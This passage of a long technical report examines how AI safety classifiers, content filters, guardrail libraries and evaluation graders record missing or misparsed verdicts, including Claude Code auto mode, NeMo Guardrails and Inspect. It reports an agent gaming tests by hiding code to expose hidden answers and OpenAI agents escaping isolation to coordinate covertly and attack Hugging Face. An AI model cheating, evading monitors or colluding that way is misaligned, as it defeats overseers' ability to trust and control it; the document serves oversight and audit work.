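The 83% would still correctly measure protection on that day, since none of the 43 actions ran. But it would not reliably predict the share of dangerous actions blocked after an engineer repairs the parser. That share would fall to 71% if the six answers were "allow", even though the classifier's judgement had not changed, and stay at 83% if they were "block". An evaluator who had stored the answers could find out which before releasing the repair.

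### What an unreadable answer can conceal

When auto mode blocks an action without a verdict, a safety filter may have refused the classifier's request. Anthropic explains that content from earlier in the conversation can trigger this filter even if the action under review is harmless. Legitimate security work seems especially likely to be affected. Retrying doesn't help, because the same content triggers the filter again. The user has to approve the action in another mode or start a new conversation.

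The answer may also be incomplete because the reasoning stage ran out of tokens before it reached a verdict, as in the previous section's worked example. A company's network can also cause a missing verdict, and a new prompt or a better model would not fix that. If verdicts from the server are repeatedly missing, Anthropic advises users who connect through a gateway to check whether it cuts off or rewrites streamed responses.

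A model update can change the format of the classifier's answers. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described it, and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default. Anthropic can also switch the model remotely, and some sessions fall back to the model the user chose. A new model might judge every action correctly but add a sentence before the expected tag, and a strict parser would then reject the answer.

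Tool calls can contain text that the agent copied from a file or web page, and the most worrying possibility is that this text led the classifier to produce something other than a verdict. The block would still stop the action, but the security team would want to read the classifier's answer and trace the text to its source, because someone may have planted it. If the log contained only the label "unparseable", the team could not tell a possible attack from a formatting error such as a missing bracket.

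Checking whether a failure repeats on the same input is a simple way to separate random faults from these more persistent causes. If each answer independently has a 0.5% chance of being unreadable, two unreadable answers in a row should occur about once in 40,000 cases. A repeated failure is therefore a strong sign that something about the input, the model or the connection is responsible. This check is another reason to log each attempt separately, including unreadable answers from the fast stage, even when the reasoning stage then gives a clear verdict and the user notices nothing.

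### Should the classifier fail closed?

The main argument for blocking is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Let *q* be the probability that an action without a verdict is dangerous, *L* the loss if it runs, and *c* the cost of blocking a harmless action. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

*qL* > (1 − *q*)*c*.

Suppose one such action in 1,000 is dangerous and a needless block wastes a minute. Blocking is then worthwhile if the dangerous action would destroy more than about 17 hours of work, which deleting a shared branch or a production database could easily do. Needless blocks in auto mode are also fairly minor. Anthropic says one usually leads to a single retry, after which the agent finds another way.

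The probability *q* may also be higher for these actions than for others. Under the two-stage design, the fast stage has usually already flagged an action that is blocked because the classifier's answer cannot be read. Long or strange inputs may also be more likely both to confuse the classifier and to contain something harmful. If the system failed open, actions would go unmonitored during every outage, and anyone able to disrupt the classifier could get past it. finisky makes the related point that a security check should not quietly disappear when it breaks.

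Claude Code could instead ask the user whenever the classifier's answer cannot be read, as it does in interactive sessions when the conversation is too long. This would avoid needless blocks and leave the decision with the person responsible. But in the experiment with professional testers, people refused fewer than one dangerous command in seven. They might do better if the prompt explained that the automatic check had failed, but Anthropic didn't test that. Many sessions also run with nobody present to answer.

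Failing closed can stop an agent halfway through a series of changes and leave a system in a worse state than if the agent had finished or never started. The agent may also abandon a sound method because it takes the block as a judgement on the action. Anthropic addressed this second problem for refused requests by telling Claude that the denial does not mean the action was judged unsafe.

Frequent blocks without explanation could also drive users away from the classifier. Many people already start sessions with no permission checks, and more might return to that mode, where failing closed can't protect them.

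Blocking still seems better for an agent that can run shell commands. Most of the objections concern how often the classifier fails and what people learn when it does, and a developer can address both without letting unchecked actions run.

### Recording a missing verdict

The simplest change is to record the classifier's result as "allow", "block" or "no verdict", with a separate field for the action taken. Claude Code would still block after "no verdict", but the record would show that the classifier had not judged the action. Test reports could then separate the share of dangerous actions that the classifier identified from the share that were blocked only by default. Anthropic's messages to the user already make this distinction, and the saved record needs to include it so that someone can count each kind of block months later.

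One part of auto mode already distinguishes the two. When a subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did. According to Anthropic, if a safety check rejects that review request, Claude Code still passes the subagent's results to the receiving agent, but adds a warning that the work is unreviewed and untrusted.

The record in the transcript is less informative, even after the mid-2026 release that added denial reasons to it. In version 2.1.208 and later, the agent in most sessions receives the fixed phrase "Blocked by classifier" instead of a written explanation. If the transcript stores only that phrase, a reader can tell that a block occurred but not which rule or evidence caused it. It is unclear whether the optional log of the model's response text includes the classifier's answers.

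The raw answer is harder to recover. Anthropic advises users who get an unreadable answer to restart in debug mode, which writes the classifier's response to the debug log, and repeat the action. But the next attempt usually succeeds, so the log will probably contain a normal answer, not the failed one. Diagnosing an intermittent fault requires the client to save the answer the first time. Claude Code Internals reports that the code already includes an option to save the classifier's requests and responses to disk, but only for Anthropic's staff.

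The classifier's answers need little storage. If the reasoning stage examined 850 of 10,000 actions and used its full 4,096 tokens each time, it would produce about 3.5 million tokens, or roughly 14 megabytes of text. The inputs are much larger. finisky quotes a code comment that puts the expected length of the classifier's input at about 60% to 80% of the agent's own. A developer could avoid storing the same text twice by keeping the transcript, the version of the code that trims it, and a hash of the resulting input. An investigator could then rebuild the input and check it against the hash. The classifier's reasoning can also contain code and confidential details, so the stored answers need the same access rules as the transcript.

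An alarm on the rate of missing verdicts would reveal failures as they happen. Suppose an organisation's agents produce 2,000 answers an hour and 0.5% normally fail, or about 10 an hour. If failures are independent, an alarm set at 20 failures an hour would go off by chance about once every 290 hours. If the failure rate doubled, the alarm would go off within the first hour about half the time. The ten extra blocks an hour could easily go unnoticed in the normal variation in total denials.

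Auto mode has a simpler alarm. Anthropic says that since version 2.1.280, auto mode stops the agent's turn after ten consecutive responses without a verdict from the server. Earlier versions denied each action and carried on. The new limit works well for a complete outage but would almost never detect a partial fault. Even if 5% of responses had no verdict, ten in a row would occur by chance in only about one in ten trillion sequences of ten. The rate of missing verdicts across many actions and sessions is a much more sensitive measure.

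Only someone who can see many sessions can calculate that rate. A user who gets one unreadable answer a week can't tell a faulty update from bad luck, but an organisation that collects records from hundreds of users could. Anthropic can also calculate the rate when the check runs on its own servers. When the alarm goes off, engineers should keep blocking actions that get unreadable answers while they read the stored answers, compare the affected model and software versions, and restore the previous version if an update caused the fault.

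## Content filters and guardrail libraries: the opposite default and its records

Auto mode checks commands on a user's machine, while many other safety classifiers check text, such as chatbot prompts and answers. Two widely available products of this kind fail open by default. What the software returns with the unchecked text determines whether anyone can find it later.

### Microsoft's content filter

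Microsoft runs a content filter on prompts and answers for the OpenAI models it offers through its Azure cloud service. According to Microsoft, a prompt that the filter blocks returns an HTTP 400 error. A blocked answer normally comes back empty, with `content_filter` as its finish reason (another name for the stop reason). Streamed answers arrive in segments, so a user may already have read part of an answer when the filter stops the rest. If the customer enables annotations, the response also includes a severity level for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and a true-or-false value for whether the filter acted.

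The service fails open if the filter is down or takes too long, so the request still completes, but without filtering. According to Microsoft's long-standing documentation, the response has the ordinary success status, and an error with the code `content_filter_error` appears in place of the filter's results to mark the response as unfiltered.

The mark helps only if the customer's software checks for it. A program will treat the unfiltered answer as clean if it checks only for a 400 error or a `content_filter` finish reason, or if it reads the true-or-false value and assumes "false" when it is missing. Customers can count the unfiltered answers later and run them through a filter only if they stored the whole response, because the text alone doesn't show which answers were unfiltered.

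### OpenAI's Guardrails library

A guardrail library is code that a developer installs around a model to check its inputs and outputs. OpenAI's version replaces the ordinary client software and can run checks before the model call, alongside it or on the generated text. When a check finds a violation, it triggers what OpenAI's *Tripwires* calls a tripwire, which blocks execution by default.

When a check cannot run, the library returns `tripwire_triggered=False` by default and the request continues, according to OpenAI's *Quickstart*. Developers can set `raise_guardrail_errors=True` to raise an exception instead. The *Quickstart* calls the default "fail-safe" and the strict setting "fail-secure", but Saltzer and Schroeder used "fail-safe defaults" for systems that refuse access. An auditor who reads "fail-safe" in a configuration document could easily assume that the request is blocked when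 a check cannot run.

The quickstart's example of an execution error is an invalid model name. Unlike a temporary network outage, a mistyped name would disable the check on every request until someone corrected it. Every result would have `tripwire_triggered=False`, as if the message had passed, so a dashboard would show no violations. A developer could catch this by regularly sending a message that the check should block.

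Mend, a software security company, has a library with a similar interface and the same default. Mend's *Error handling* describes a result that includes the field `execution_failed=True` and the original exception. The request still continues, but the application can detect that the check failed and decide what to do. OpenAI's quickstart doesn't mention an equivalent field, though the library may have one.

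Letting text through is easier to justify than letting commands through, since a developer can often check a chatbot's answer afterwards and withdraw it. But OpenAI also offers the library for agents, where it checks for hostile instructions before and after each tool call. A developer who uses it to guard tool calls that can delete files or send data should make sure execution errors stop the call.

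### The strings that parsers look for

The fields above cover checks that did not run. If a check runs and the model returns text, the outcome depends on the parser. According to Mozilla.ai's page *Llama Guard*, Meta's safety classifier of that name answers "safe", or "unsafe" followed by codes for the violated categories, from S1 for violent crimes to S14 for abuse of a code interpreter. The format has no code for content the model could not judge, so the calling program has to decide what any other answer means.

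NeMo Guardrails, an open-source library from the chip company NVIDIA, can run Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and several of NVIDIA's own classifiers. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.llm.output_parsers* lists a different parser for each answer format. The general one, `is_content_safe`, searches for four keywords. Two others parse JSON with fields such as "User Safety". Another two parse answers from Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, a model that can write out its reasoning before a line such as "Prompt harm: unharmful".

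| Parser | Reads as safe | Reads as unsafe | When it finds neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| `is_content_safe` in NeMo Guardrails | "safe" or "no" | "unsafe" or "yes" | Typically unsafe, at least for an empty answer |
| Nemotron reasoning parser in NeMo Guardrails | "unharmful" | "harmful" | Returns "harmful" |
| Mozilla.ai's parser for the same Nemotron model | "unharmful" | "harmful" | Not valid, with `parse_failure` set to true |

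Both vocabularies have the problem that made a grader read INCORRECT as CORRECT. A search for "safe" also matches "unsafe" and passes harmful text, while a search for "harmful" also matches "unharmful" and blocks harmless text, which users are more likely to notice. NVIDIA's description of `is_content_safe` lists the rule for "safe" first. To avoid the first error, the code has to test for "unsafe" before "safe" or match whole words, and the description doesn't specify which it does.

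Matching whole words would not prevent every misparse. "There is no safe way to answer this" contains "no" and "safe" but neither "unsafe" nor "yes", so under the documented rules the parser would approve the text.

The meaning of "yes" also depends on the question. In the library's fact-checking task, "yes" means the text is acceptable, so the code has to invert the parser's result. An investigator who finds only "yes" in a log also needs the prompt to know whether the model approved the text.

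### Text before and after the label

The source code of NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails 0.17.0, from October 2025, limits the classifier's answer to three tokens unless the developer sets another limit. Three tokens are enough for "safe", but a reasoning model would use them all before reaching its label. According to NVIDIA's *Content Safety*, a reasoning model that runs out of tokens returns empty text with "length" as its finish reason, the library logs a warning, and the parser typically treats the empty text as unsafe. A team that switched to a reasoning classifier without changing the limit could therefore block every message.

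The default is now 1,024 tokens, and NVIDIA's example for a reasoning classifier sets 2,048. This should make truncation much rarer, but the remaining cases probably won't be random. The classifier may fail most often on difficult or unusually long messages, where its judgement matters most, because they may need the most reasoning.

A higher limit can cause a different error with `is_content_safe`. NVIDIA's sample prompt for ShieldGemma tells the model to begin with "Yes" or "No" and then explain its answer step by step. The three-token limit cut off nearly all of the explanation, but with 1,024 tokens the explanation reaches the parser, and it may well contain "safe", "no" or "yes" in ordinary sentences. If the answer contains keywords from both columns of the table, the verdict depends on which one the code tests first. A parser that read only the first word would suit this prompt better.

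The Nemotron parser avoids this problem by removing the marked reasoning before it searches for the label. This works only if the marks are intact, and the library has changed how it handles reasoning more than once. GitPedia's *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails*, a third-party copy of the project's release list, records that version 0.18.0 moved reasoning into a separate field instead of placing it in front of the answer, and that version 0.20.0 fixed a bug that leaked reasoning from one model call into another. It is unclear from the entries whether either problem ever changed a safety verdict.

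The Mozilla.ai and NVIDIA implementations both fail closed when they can't parse the Nemotron model's answer, but they return different records. NVIDIA's helper function returns "harmful", just as it does when the model judges the text harmful. Mozilla.ai's version, described in *Nemotron Content Safety*, sets `parse_failure` to true and keeps the model's full output, including its reasoning. A developer can block the text in both cases, but only Mozilla.ai's record shows that the model gave no verdict.

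Mozilla.ai's published test results do not yet use this. They give false positive rates of 26% on XSTest and 67% on OR-Bench, two sets of prompts that test whether a system rejects harmless requests. The tests appear to use the classifier's valid-or-not result directly. If so, a parse failure on a harmless prompt counts as a false positive. The page doesn't give the number of parse failures, so it is unclear how much of the 67% reflects the model's judgement.

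### Bugs in NeMo Guardrails and their fixes

The 0.17.0 code also shows how a pipeline can fail closed in one function and open in the next. After the parser returns its result, a second function checks a field named `allowed` to decide whether to block the model's answer. If the field is missing, the function assumes it is true and lets the answer through. The built-in check always supplies the field, so this default would matter only if someone changed the check or added one with a different output.

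The same code needs the parser to return a list whose first item is true or false, but doesn't check that it does. If a developer wrote a custom parser that returned the word "unsafe" instead of a list, Python would split the word into letters and take "u" as the first item. Python treats any non-empty text as true, so the pipeline would allow the answer. This example comes from reading the code, not from a reported incident, but it shows that the pipeline can misinterpret a label after the parser has read it correctly.

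Version 0.24.0 removed the old system for converting results into blocks. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, checks can now return an explicit decision to allow, block or transform the text, and code that still uses the old conversion option gets an error. IORails, a newer part of the library that runs checks on inputs and outputs, now distinguishes a policy block from a failure to run the check, and its checks on streamed output fail closed if they break.

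The same release stopped treating errors in parsing content-safety answers as "successful checks". It is unclear from the notes whether the affected text had passed or the software had only recorded that the check ran. Either way, an operator who counted failed checks would have missed these errors. The release also made a server endpoint return an error when the requested checks can't run on a message. Previously, the endpoint could return a passing result.

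The next version, 0.24.1, enabled the content-safety checks to parse responses from Nemotron 3.5. As with auto mode's classifier, a new model can require a new parser even if it classifies at least as accurately as the old one.

### Reading the label's probability instead

A program with access to a model's token probabilities can avoid parsing text. It looks at the first position of the answer and compares the probability of the "unsafe" token, *p*ᵤ, with that of the "safe" token, *p*ₛ:

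*s* = *p*ᵤ / (*p*ᵤ + *p*ₛ).

The score *s* is always between 0 and 1, and the program blocks the text if *s* exceeds a chosen threshold. Using a score avoids the parse failures described above. It also preserves information that the label discards. Scores of 0.02 and 0.48 would both usually appear as "safe" in text, but the second is nearly even odds. An engineer who has stored the scores can test a stricter threshold without running the model again.

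But the formula gives a score even when the model was not about to give a verdict. Suppose the model is starting a refusal and gives "I" a probability of 0.95, "unsafe" 0.003 and "safe" 0.001. The score is 0.75, which looks like a fairly confident judgement that the text is unsafe. A text parser would receive "I can't help with that" and could report a parse failure. With a reasoning model, the first token usually opens the reasoning, so the program has to find the label's position before calculating a meaningful score.

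In this example, the sum *p*ᵤ + *p*ₛ is only 0.004, so the model would almost certainly have written something other than either label. A program could record "no verdict" whenever the sum is below, say, 0.5. The log should therefore keep both probabilities and the generated text, not just the score. Some hosted services return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, so one of the labels may be missing and the calculation can fail.

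### How unlabelled errors distort the counts

Suppose a classifier receives 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages, and the check fails on 10% of each group. When it works, it flags 90% of the harmful messages and 2% of the harmless ones. The table shows what an evaluator would find.

| Treatment of errors | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open, no error field | 81 of 100 (81%) | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) |
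| Fail closed, no error field | 91 of 100 (91%) | 118 of 1,000 (11.8%) |
| Either default, errors counted separately | 81 of 90 judged (90%), 10 without a verdict | 18 of 900 judged (2%), 100 without a verdict |

Although the model's judgement is identical in all three rows, failing open makes the classifier look worse at catching harmful messages and slightly better at leaving harmless ones alone. Failing closed has the opposite effect on both figures, as in the auto mode examples, and here makes the classifier look nearly six times as likely to flag a harmless message.

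In live use, the operator doesn't know in advance which messages are harmful, so they have only the totals, which are 99 flagged messages for the fail-open system and 209 for the fail-closed one. A company that switched from fail-open to fail-closed would see its count of supposedly harmful messages more than double, even if users sent the same messages.

An error field corrects these rates but doesn't supply the missing verdicts. If harmful messages cause errors more often than harmless ones, because they are longer or because an attacker designed them to break the check, the classifier's 90% success rate on judged messages will overstate how well it would have done on the rest. To measure that, an engineer would have to rescore the stored raw outputs and rerun the classifier on any message that never received an answer.

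## Inspect: evaluation logs that allow a verdict to be recomputed

Rescoring stored outputs is a routine operation in Inspect, an open-source framework developed by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, for testing AI models. In an Inspect evaluation, a model or agent attempts a set of tasks, called samples, and a program called a scorer judges each attempt. To judge free text, the scorer often sends it to a second model, the grader, and parses the reply. A grader's reply can therefore fail to parse or be misparsed, just as a monitor's can. But scoring usually happens after the attempt has ended and doesn't block any actions, so an evaluator who finds a misparsed reply months later can often fully correct the result.

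### What the log holds

Inspect writes a log for each task it runs. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, the log contains the configuration, the overall results, a status (started, success, cancelled or error) and the samples, each with its input, target answer, output and score. UK AISI's *inspect log* describes a command that can rebuild the log from a temporary database if a run crashes.

Each sample also has a list of events. The table shows the types in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* that matter most for an audit.

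| Event | What it records |
|---|---|
| Model | Messages sent, tools offered, settings, output, number of retries, any error and, for some calls, the raw API request and response |
| Tool | Function, arguments, result, any error, and how much of the result Inspect cut |
| Approval | Proposed tool call, name of the approver, decision (approve, modify, reject, escalate or terminate) and an optional explanation |
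| Sandbox | Commands, and file reads and writes, in the agent's isolated environment, with text cut to 100 lines |
| Score | Score, target answer, and whether the score came during the attempt or at the end |
| Error | The error that affected the sample |

The approval event is Inspect's closest equivalent to a log entry for a live monitor. It has no field for the approver's raw output, so an investigator can recover a model approver's raw output only if Inspect also logged that model call.

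By default, Inspect keeps the raw API request and response for the first few calls to each model and for every call that ends in an error. The option `--log-model-api` keeps them for all calls, but only if the code connecting Inspect to the model's provider returns them. UK AISI's *Model APIs* describes returning them as optional. For most providers, Inspect also logs the identifier of each request, including retries, so an evaluator can ask the provider about a specific request.

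The other model events contain the same exchange after Inspect converts it to its own format, and the conversion can lose text. UK AISI's *Changelog* lists a July 2026 fix for models on Amazon's Bedrock service. Before the fix, when a model wrote text or reasoning in the same turn as a tool call, Inspect kept only the call. For those runs, only a raw response would still contain the missing words.

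### Wrong answers, errors and missing verdicts

Inspect distinguishes three outcomes when scoring a sample: the scorer returns a verdict, fails with an error, or finishes without a verdict, in which case the sample is "unscored". UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four samples: one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one scoring error and one grader reply that the parser can't read. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5, because only the first two count. It also reports two scored samples and one unscored, and records the error with its sample.

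Inspect counts an unreadable reply against the tested model only if that model, rather than the grader, wrote it. If the model ignores a required format, the built-in scorers that extract answers by pattern mark the answer incorrect, with the reason `invalid_response_format`. If the grader's reply is unreadable, the sample has no verdict and the reason is `grader_failed`. Inspect keeps the grader's reply in the score's explanation, so someone can read it later.

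This treatment of graders dates from version 0.3.245, released on July 8, 2026. Earlier versions marked the tested model's answer incorrect when the grader's reply was unreadable. Suppose a grader marks 60 answers correct and 30 incorrect, and gives 10 unreadable replies. The old version would report 60% accuracy (60 of 100) and the new one 67% (60 of 90). Someone comparing a June result with an August one could mistake this change in scoring for an improvement in the model.

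More generally, let *c* be the number of answers read as correct, *u* the number of unreadable verdicts and *N* the total. There are three common ways to calculate accuracy:

- unreadable verdicts count as failures: *c* / *N*
- unreadable verdicts are missing: *c* / (*N* − *u*)
- unreadable verdicts count as passes: (*c* + *u*) / *N*

If the other verdicts are right, the accuracy the grader would have reported without parse failures lies between the first and third figures, which differ by *u* / *N*. At the failure rates in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, this gap would be 24 percentage points for one judge in the pilot but at most 0.2 points in the main experiment. A wide gap can reverse a ranking, as it did in *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*. The second formula gives a single plausible number, but it assumes that the unreadable cases resemble the rest.

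Repeated attempts can hide missing verdicts. If Inspect runs a sample twice and gets one correct verdict and one unscored result, by default it leaves the unscored result out of the average and gives the sample a full score of 1. The summary then shows one scored sample and none unscored. The individual results still contain the failure, so an evaluator who wants the grader's failure rate has to calculate it from them.

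Inspect's built-in graders don't query the grading model again when its reply is unreadable. Inspect can retry after an API error, but this may rerun the whole sample, including the tested model's attempt. The new verdict may then be about a different answer from the one the grader first received.

### Misparses in the built-in scorers

Inspect's graders normally end their reply with a line such as "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect. A parser can easily misread this format. By default, an R version of the same grader, from the tidyverse family of packages, looks for "GRADE:" followed by an upper- or lowercase C, P or I, and accepts any text after that letter. If the grader wrote "GRADE: Cannot be determined", the parser would take the C and record the answer as correct.

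Inspect has had similar errors. UK AISI fixed these between June and September 2026:

| Version | Text in question | Earlier behaviour | Behaviour after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3.242 | Grader's verdict in lowercase, or with invisible formatting marks near the colon | Could give a wrong score without warning | Inspect reads the verdict |
| 0.3.259 | Grader's final verdict is a letter the instructions didn't offer | Took a grade mentioned earlier in the grader's reasoning | Unscored |
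| 0.3.262 | "GRADE: CI" | Correct | Unscored |
| 0.3.264 | Tested model's multiple-choice letter in bold or in brackets | Incorrect | Inspect reads the letter |

The second case could easily go unnoticed. A grader might write "a strict reader would say GRADE: I" and then conclude with "GRADE: P" for partial credit, which the evaluator had not enabled. Inspect would have recorded "I" instead of the grader's final grade. UK AISI warned that rescoring old logs with the corrected version could change both the metrics and the number of scored samples.

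Version 0.3.262 also changed how Inspect combines votes from a panel of graders. Previously, if one of three graders gave an unreadable reply and the other two disagreed, Inspect broke the tie by the order in which the evaluator had listed the graders. It now requires a strict majority and leaves the sample unscored if there isn't one.

### Rescoring step by step

Suppose an evaluator tested a model on 500 questions and used a pattern like the one in the R package. The log shows 310 correct answers, an accuracy of 62%. While reading samples marked correct, the evaluator finds a grader reply that ends "GRADE: Cannot be determined".

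The evaluator first searches all 500 stored replies for final lines that contain anything other than a single permitted letter. The search finds 40 such replies, all recorded as correct. The evaluator then changes the pattern to accept only "C" or "I" standing alone, and runs it on all 500 replies, because the stricter pattern might reject some that the old one parsed properly. The new pattern matches "C" (correct) in 270 replies and "I" (incorrect) in 190, and finds no verdict in the remaining 40.

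Next, the evaluator has to put the corrected verdicts into the log, usually with the command `inspect score`, which runs a scorer over stored outputs without calling the tested model again. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* explains that by default the command writes a new file and adds the new scores beside the old ones. The evaluator can replace the old scores instead, but would then lose the record of what the first report relied on.

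However, if a scorer uses a grader model, `inspect score` sends the answers to the grader again. UK AISI's *inspect score* lists an option for choosing a different grader model. Some verdicts may change because the grader answers differently the second time, as judges sometimes did in *Pinned and Still Unstable*. The evaluator couldn't distinguish these changes from those caused by the corrected pattern.

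The evaluator should apply the pattern to the stored grader replies, with a short script or a custom scorer, to measure the effect of the pattern alone. The function `edit_score` can then enter each changed value. It records who made the change and why, keeps the earlier value in the score's history and recalculates the metrics. If an edit supplies new metadata, it replaces the old metadata, which may include the grader's full reply. A later reader would then have to look for that reply in the history. The history doesn't protect against deliberate falsification, since anyone who can rewrite the file can rewrite the history.

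The corrected accuracy is 270 out of 460, or 58.7%, with 8% of verdicts missing. Counting the missing verdicts as failures gives 54%, and counting them as passes gives the original 62%. The evaluator can narrow this range by sending the 40 answers to the grader again and recording the new replies as a second attempt.

A log can name scorers and settings for Inspect to load, so UK AISI advises people to rescore only logs they trust. Viewing a log or recalculating its metrics doesn't import any files the log names. An outside auditor who doubts the log's author can therefore start with these two operations, then rescore in an isolated environment with their own scorer.

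### What rescoring cannot repair

A scorer can't judge text that the log doesn't contain. Inspect cuts sandbox text to 100 lines and can shorten long tool results. Until late August 2026, it also cut long submitted answers at the size limit for tool output. If a scorer marked such an answer incorrect because the cut removed its conclusion, a better scorer would reach the same verdict on the stored text. Some scorers examine files that the agent left in its sandbox. Inspect normally deletes the sandbox after the run, so these scorers can't run again unless someone saved the files.

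The stored text may also differ from what the model received or wrote. Before version 0.3.284, if an agent program edited an earlier message, the logged inputs and outputs of past model calls could change. Version 0.3.286 fixed a bug that let an agent's commands go unrecorded in the transcript. Rescoring an affected log would give repeatable results, but they would be based on an inaccurate record.

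A wrong verdict can also change the rest of the run. If an approver mistakes a harmless tool call for a dangerous one and rejects it, Inspect doesn't run the call, and the agent has to try something else. If the decision is "terminate", the sample ends. An evaluator can later correct the label on that call, but the log doesn't show what the agent would have done if the call had run. Finding out requires a new run from the point of the decision, and even then the agent may not act as it would have in the original run.

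By default, Inspect aborts the whole run at the first sample error, so the remaining samples have no output to rescore. An evaluator can set an error tolerance before the run, or retry the interrupted run and reuse the samples that had finished.

### Scanning transcripts with Inspect Scout

A scorer usually measures one thing about each sample, such as whether the agent solved the task. The Alignment Forum post *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains why UK AISI increasingly examines the transcripts as well. For example, a pass rate doesn't show whether the agent would have solved more tasks if it had been better engineered.

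Inspect Scout is a companion tool that runs programs called scanners over stored transcripts. UK AISI's *Analysis* gives misconfigured environments, refusals and evaluation awareness (signs that a model knows it is being tested) as examples of what to look for. A scan can run long after the evaluation, so a researcher who learns of a new problem in October can search for it in logs from June. Replay, which means running a new monitor over old runs, works the same way.

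Scanners can fail too, and a failed scan must not look like a clean result. In April 2026, Meridian Labs' release notes for Scout described a case in which every result in a scan was an error. The scan's metrics came out as NaN ("not a number"), and version 0.4.25 began to leave them out. Omitting them is better than reporting a zero, which a reader would take to mean that the scanner had found nothing. But a missing number is still easy to overlook in a long table, and most scans that go wrong will fail on only some transcripts. If a scanner runs on 1,000 transcripts, fails on 30 and finds no cheating in the rest, the report should give the result as 0 of 970.

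UK AISI also lets developers use a scanner as a scorer. Its example is a check for reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. The evaluation log records the scanner's result separately from the task score, so a sample can be both "solved" and "cheated", and the evaluator can decide later how to count it.

### Three time horizons for one model

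The decision can matter far more than any of the parsing errors above. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent program (METR, 2026).

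METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
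|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three use the same runs. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

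The estimates differ so much partly because of how METR calculates a horizon. It fits a curve in which the probability of success *p* falls as the task length *t* increases:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂ *t*.

At a success rate of one half, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*). Because the slope *b* is in the denominator of the exponent, small changes in it have large effects on the horizon. With *t* in minutes and an invented value of 6 for *a*, slopes of 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43 give horizons of 12, 68 and 264 hours. The corresponding success rates on a 16-hour task are 44%, 74% and 85%.

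Results on long tasks largely determine this slope, but according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are 16 hours or longer. A horizon of 71 or 270 hours is therefore mostly an extrapolation from shorter tasks.

Discarding the disputed runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Counting the runs as failures gives a narrower interval, but it assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks without cheating, and a run in which it cheated doesn't show whether it could. New runs with the loopholes closed would be better evidence than any rescoring of the old ones.

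METR could publish all three figures because it had identified the cheating attempts separately from the successes. Any cheating attempt it missed still counts as a success in all three, and only someone with the stored transcripts could find it later and correct the figures.

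## The Hugging Face incident: reconstructing events from incomplete and falsified records

Stored transcripts were also the main evidence in an outside investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. From July 7, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program to obtain a secret string. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 discovered that they could leave messages in a shared software package repository. Many had tasks with no valid solution and looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The attack peaked between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue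 AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its own agents were responsible. It later acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes how three researchers spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing these events. Much of the report concerns the records, which had gaps, arrived in selected batches and were false in places.

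### Two sources of evidence

The investigators' first source was a copy of the part of the repository that agents used as their main message board. It held about 20 million files and directories, of which 1.2 million had names starting with the two letters that agents used to mark messages. Most of these were fragments of larger files, and reassembling them produced over 70,000 separate messages and files. The investigators and an OpenAI researcher also examined the unmarked entries and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication.

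The second source was about 1,300 transcripts, each from one agent run. They included the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens.

Messages showed what agents told each other, and transcripts showed what each agent did and why it thought it was doing so. The investigators traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them. This mattered because anyone on the board could post under any name, and at least one agent impersonated another by accident. At first the investigators weren't sure that each name belonged to a single agent. With a fuller set of transcripts, they could trace almost any message to its author and found that names were usually consistent.

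When the investigators rebuilt the list of messages from the transcripts, they got about 110,000, well above the number on the board. METR considers this an overcount, mostly because the transcripts include posts that agents tried and failed to make. An investigator with only the transcripts could easily have reported 110,000 messages.

The chains of thought also changed the explanation of the attack. The Decoder's early account, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, said the goal was to steal test solutions. It also cited Hugging Face's count of roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Logs of those actions could show what the agents downloaded but not why. The investigators used AI agents to tag the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records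 of other runs. The scorer was the primary motive for about 60%, and solutions or other runs for about 30%. The tags are provisional because the investigators had no time to check them carefully and the two motives often overlap.

### Missing times and erased activity

Each transcript had an approximate start and end time but no timestamps for the actions in between, and many agents ran for days. This makes it hard to tell which agent discovered something first or whether one agent's message prompted another's action. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't reconstruct the missing timestamps within the time and computing power available.

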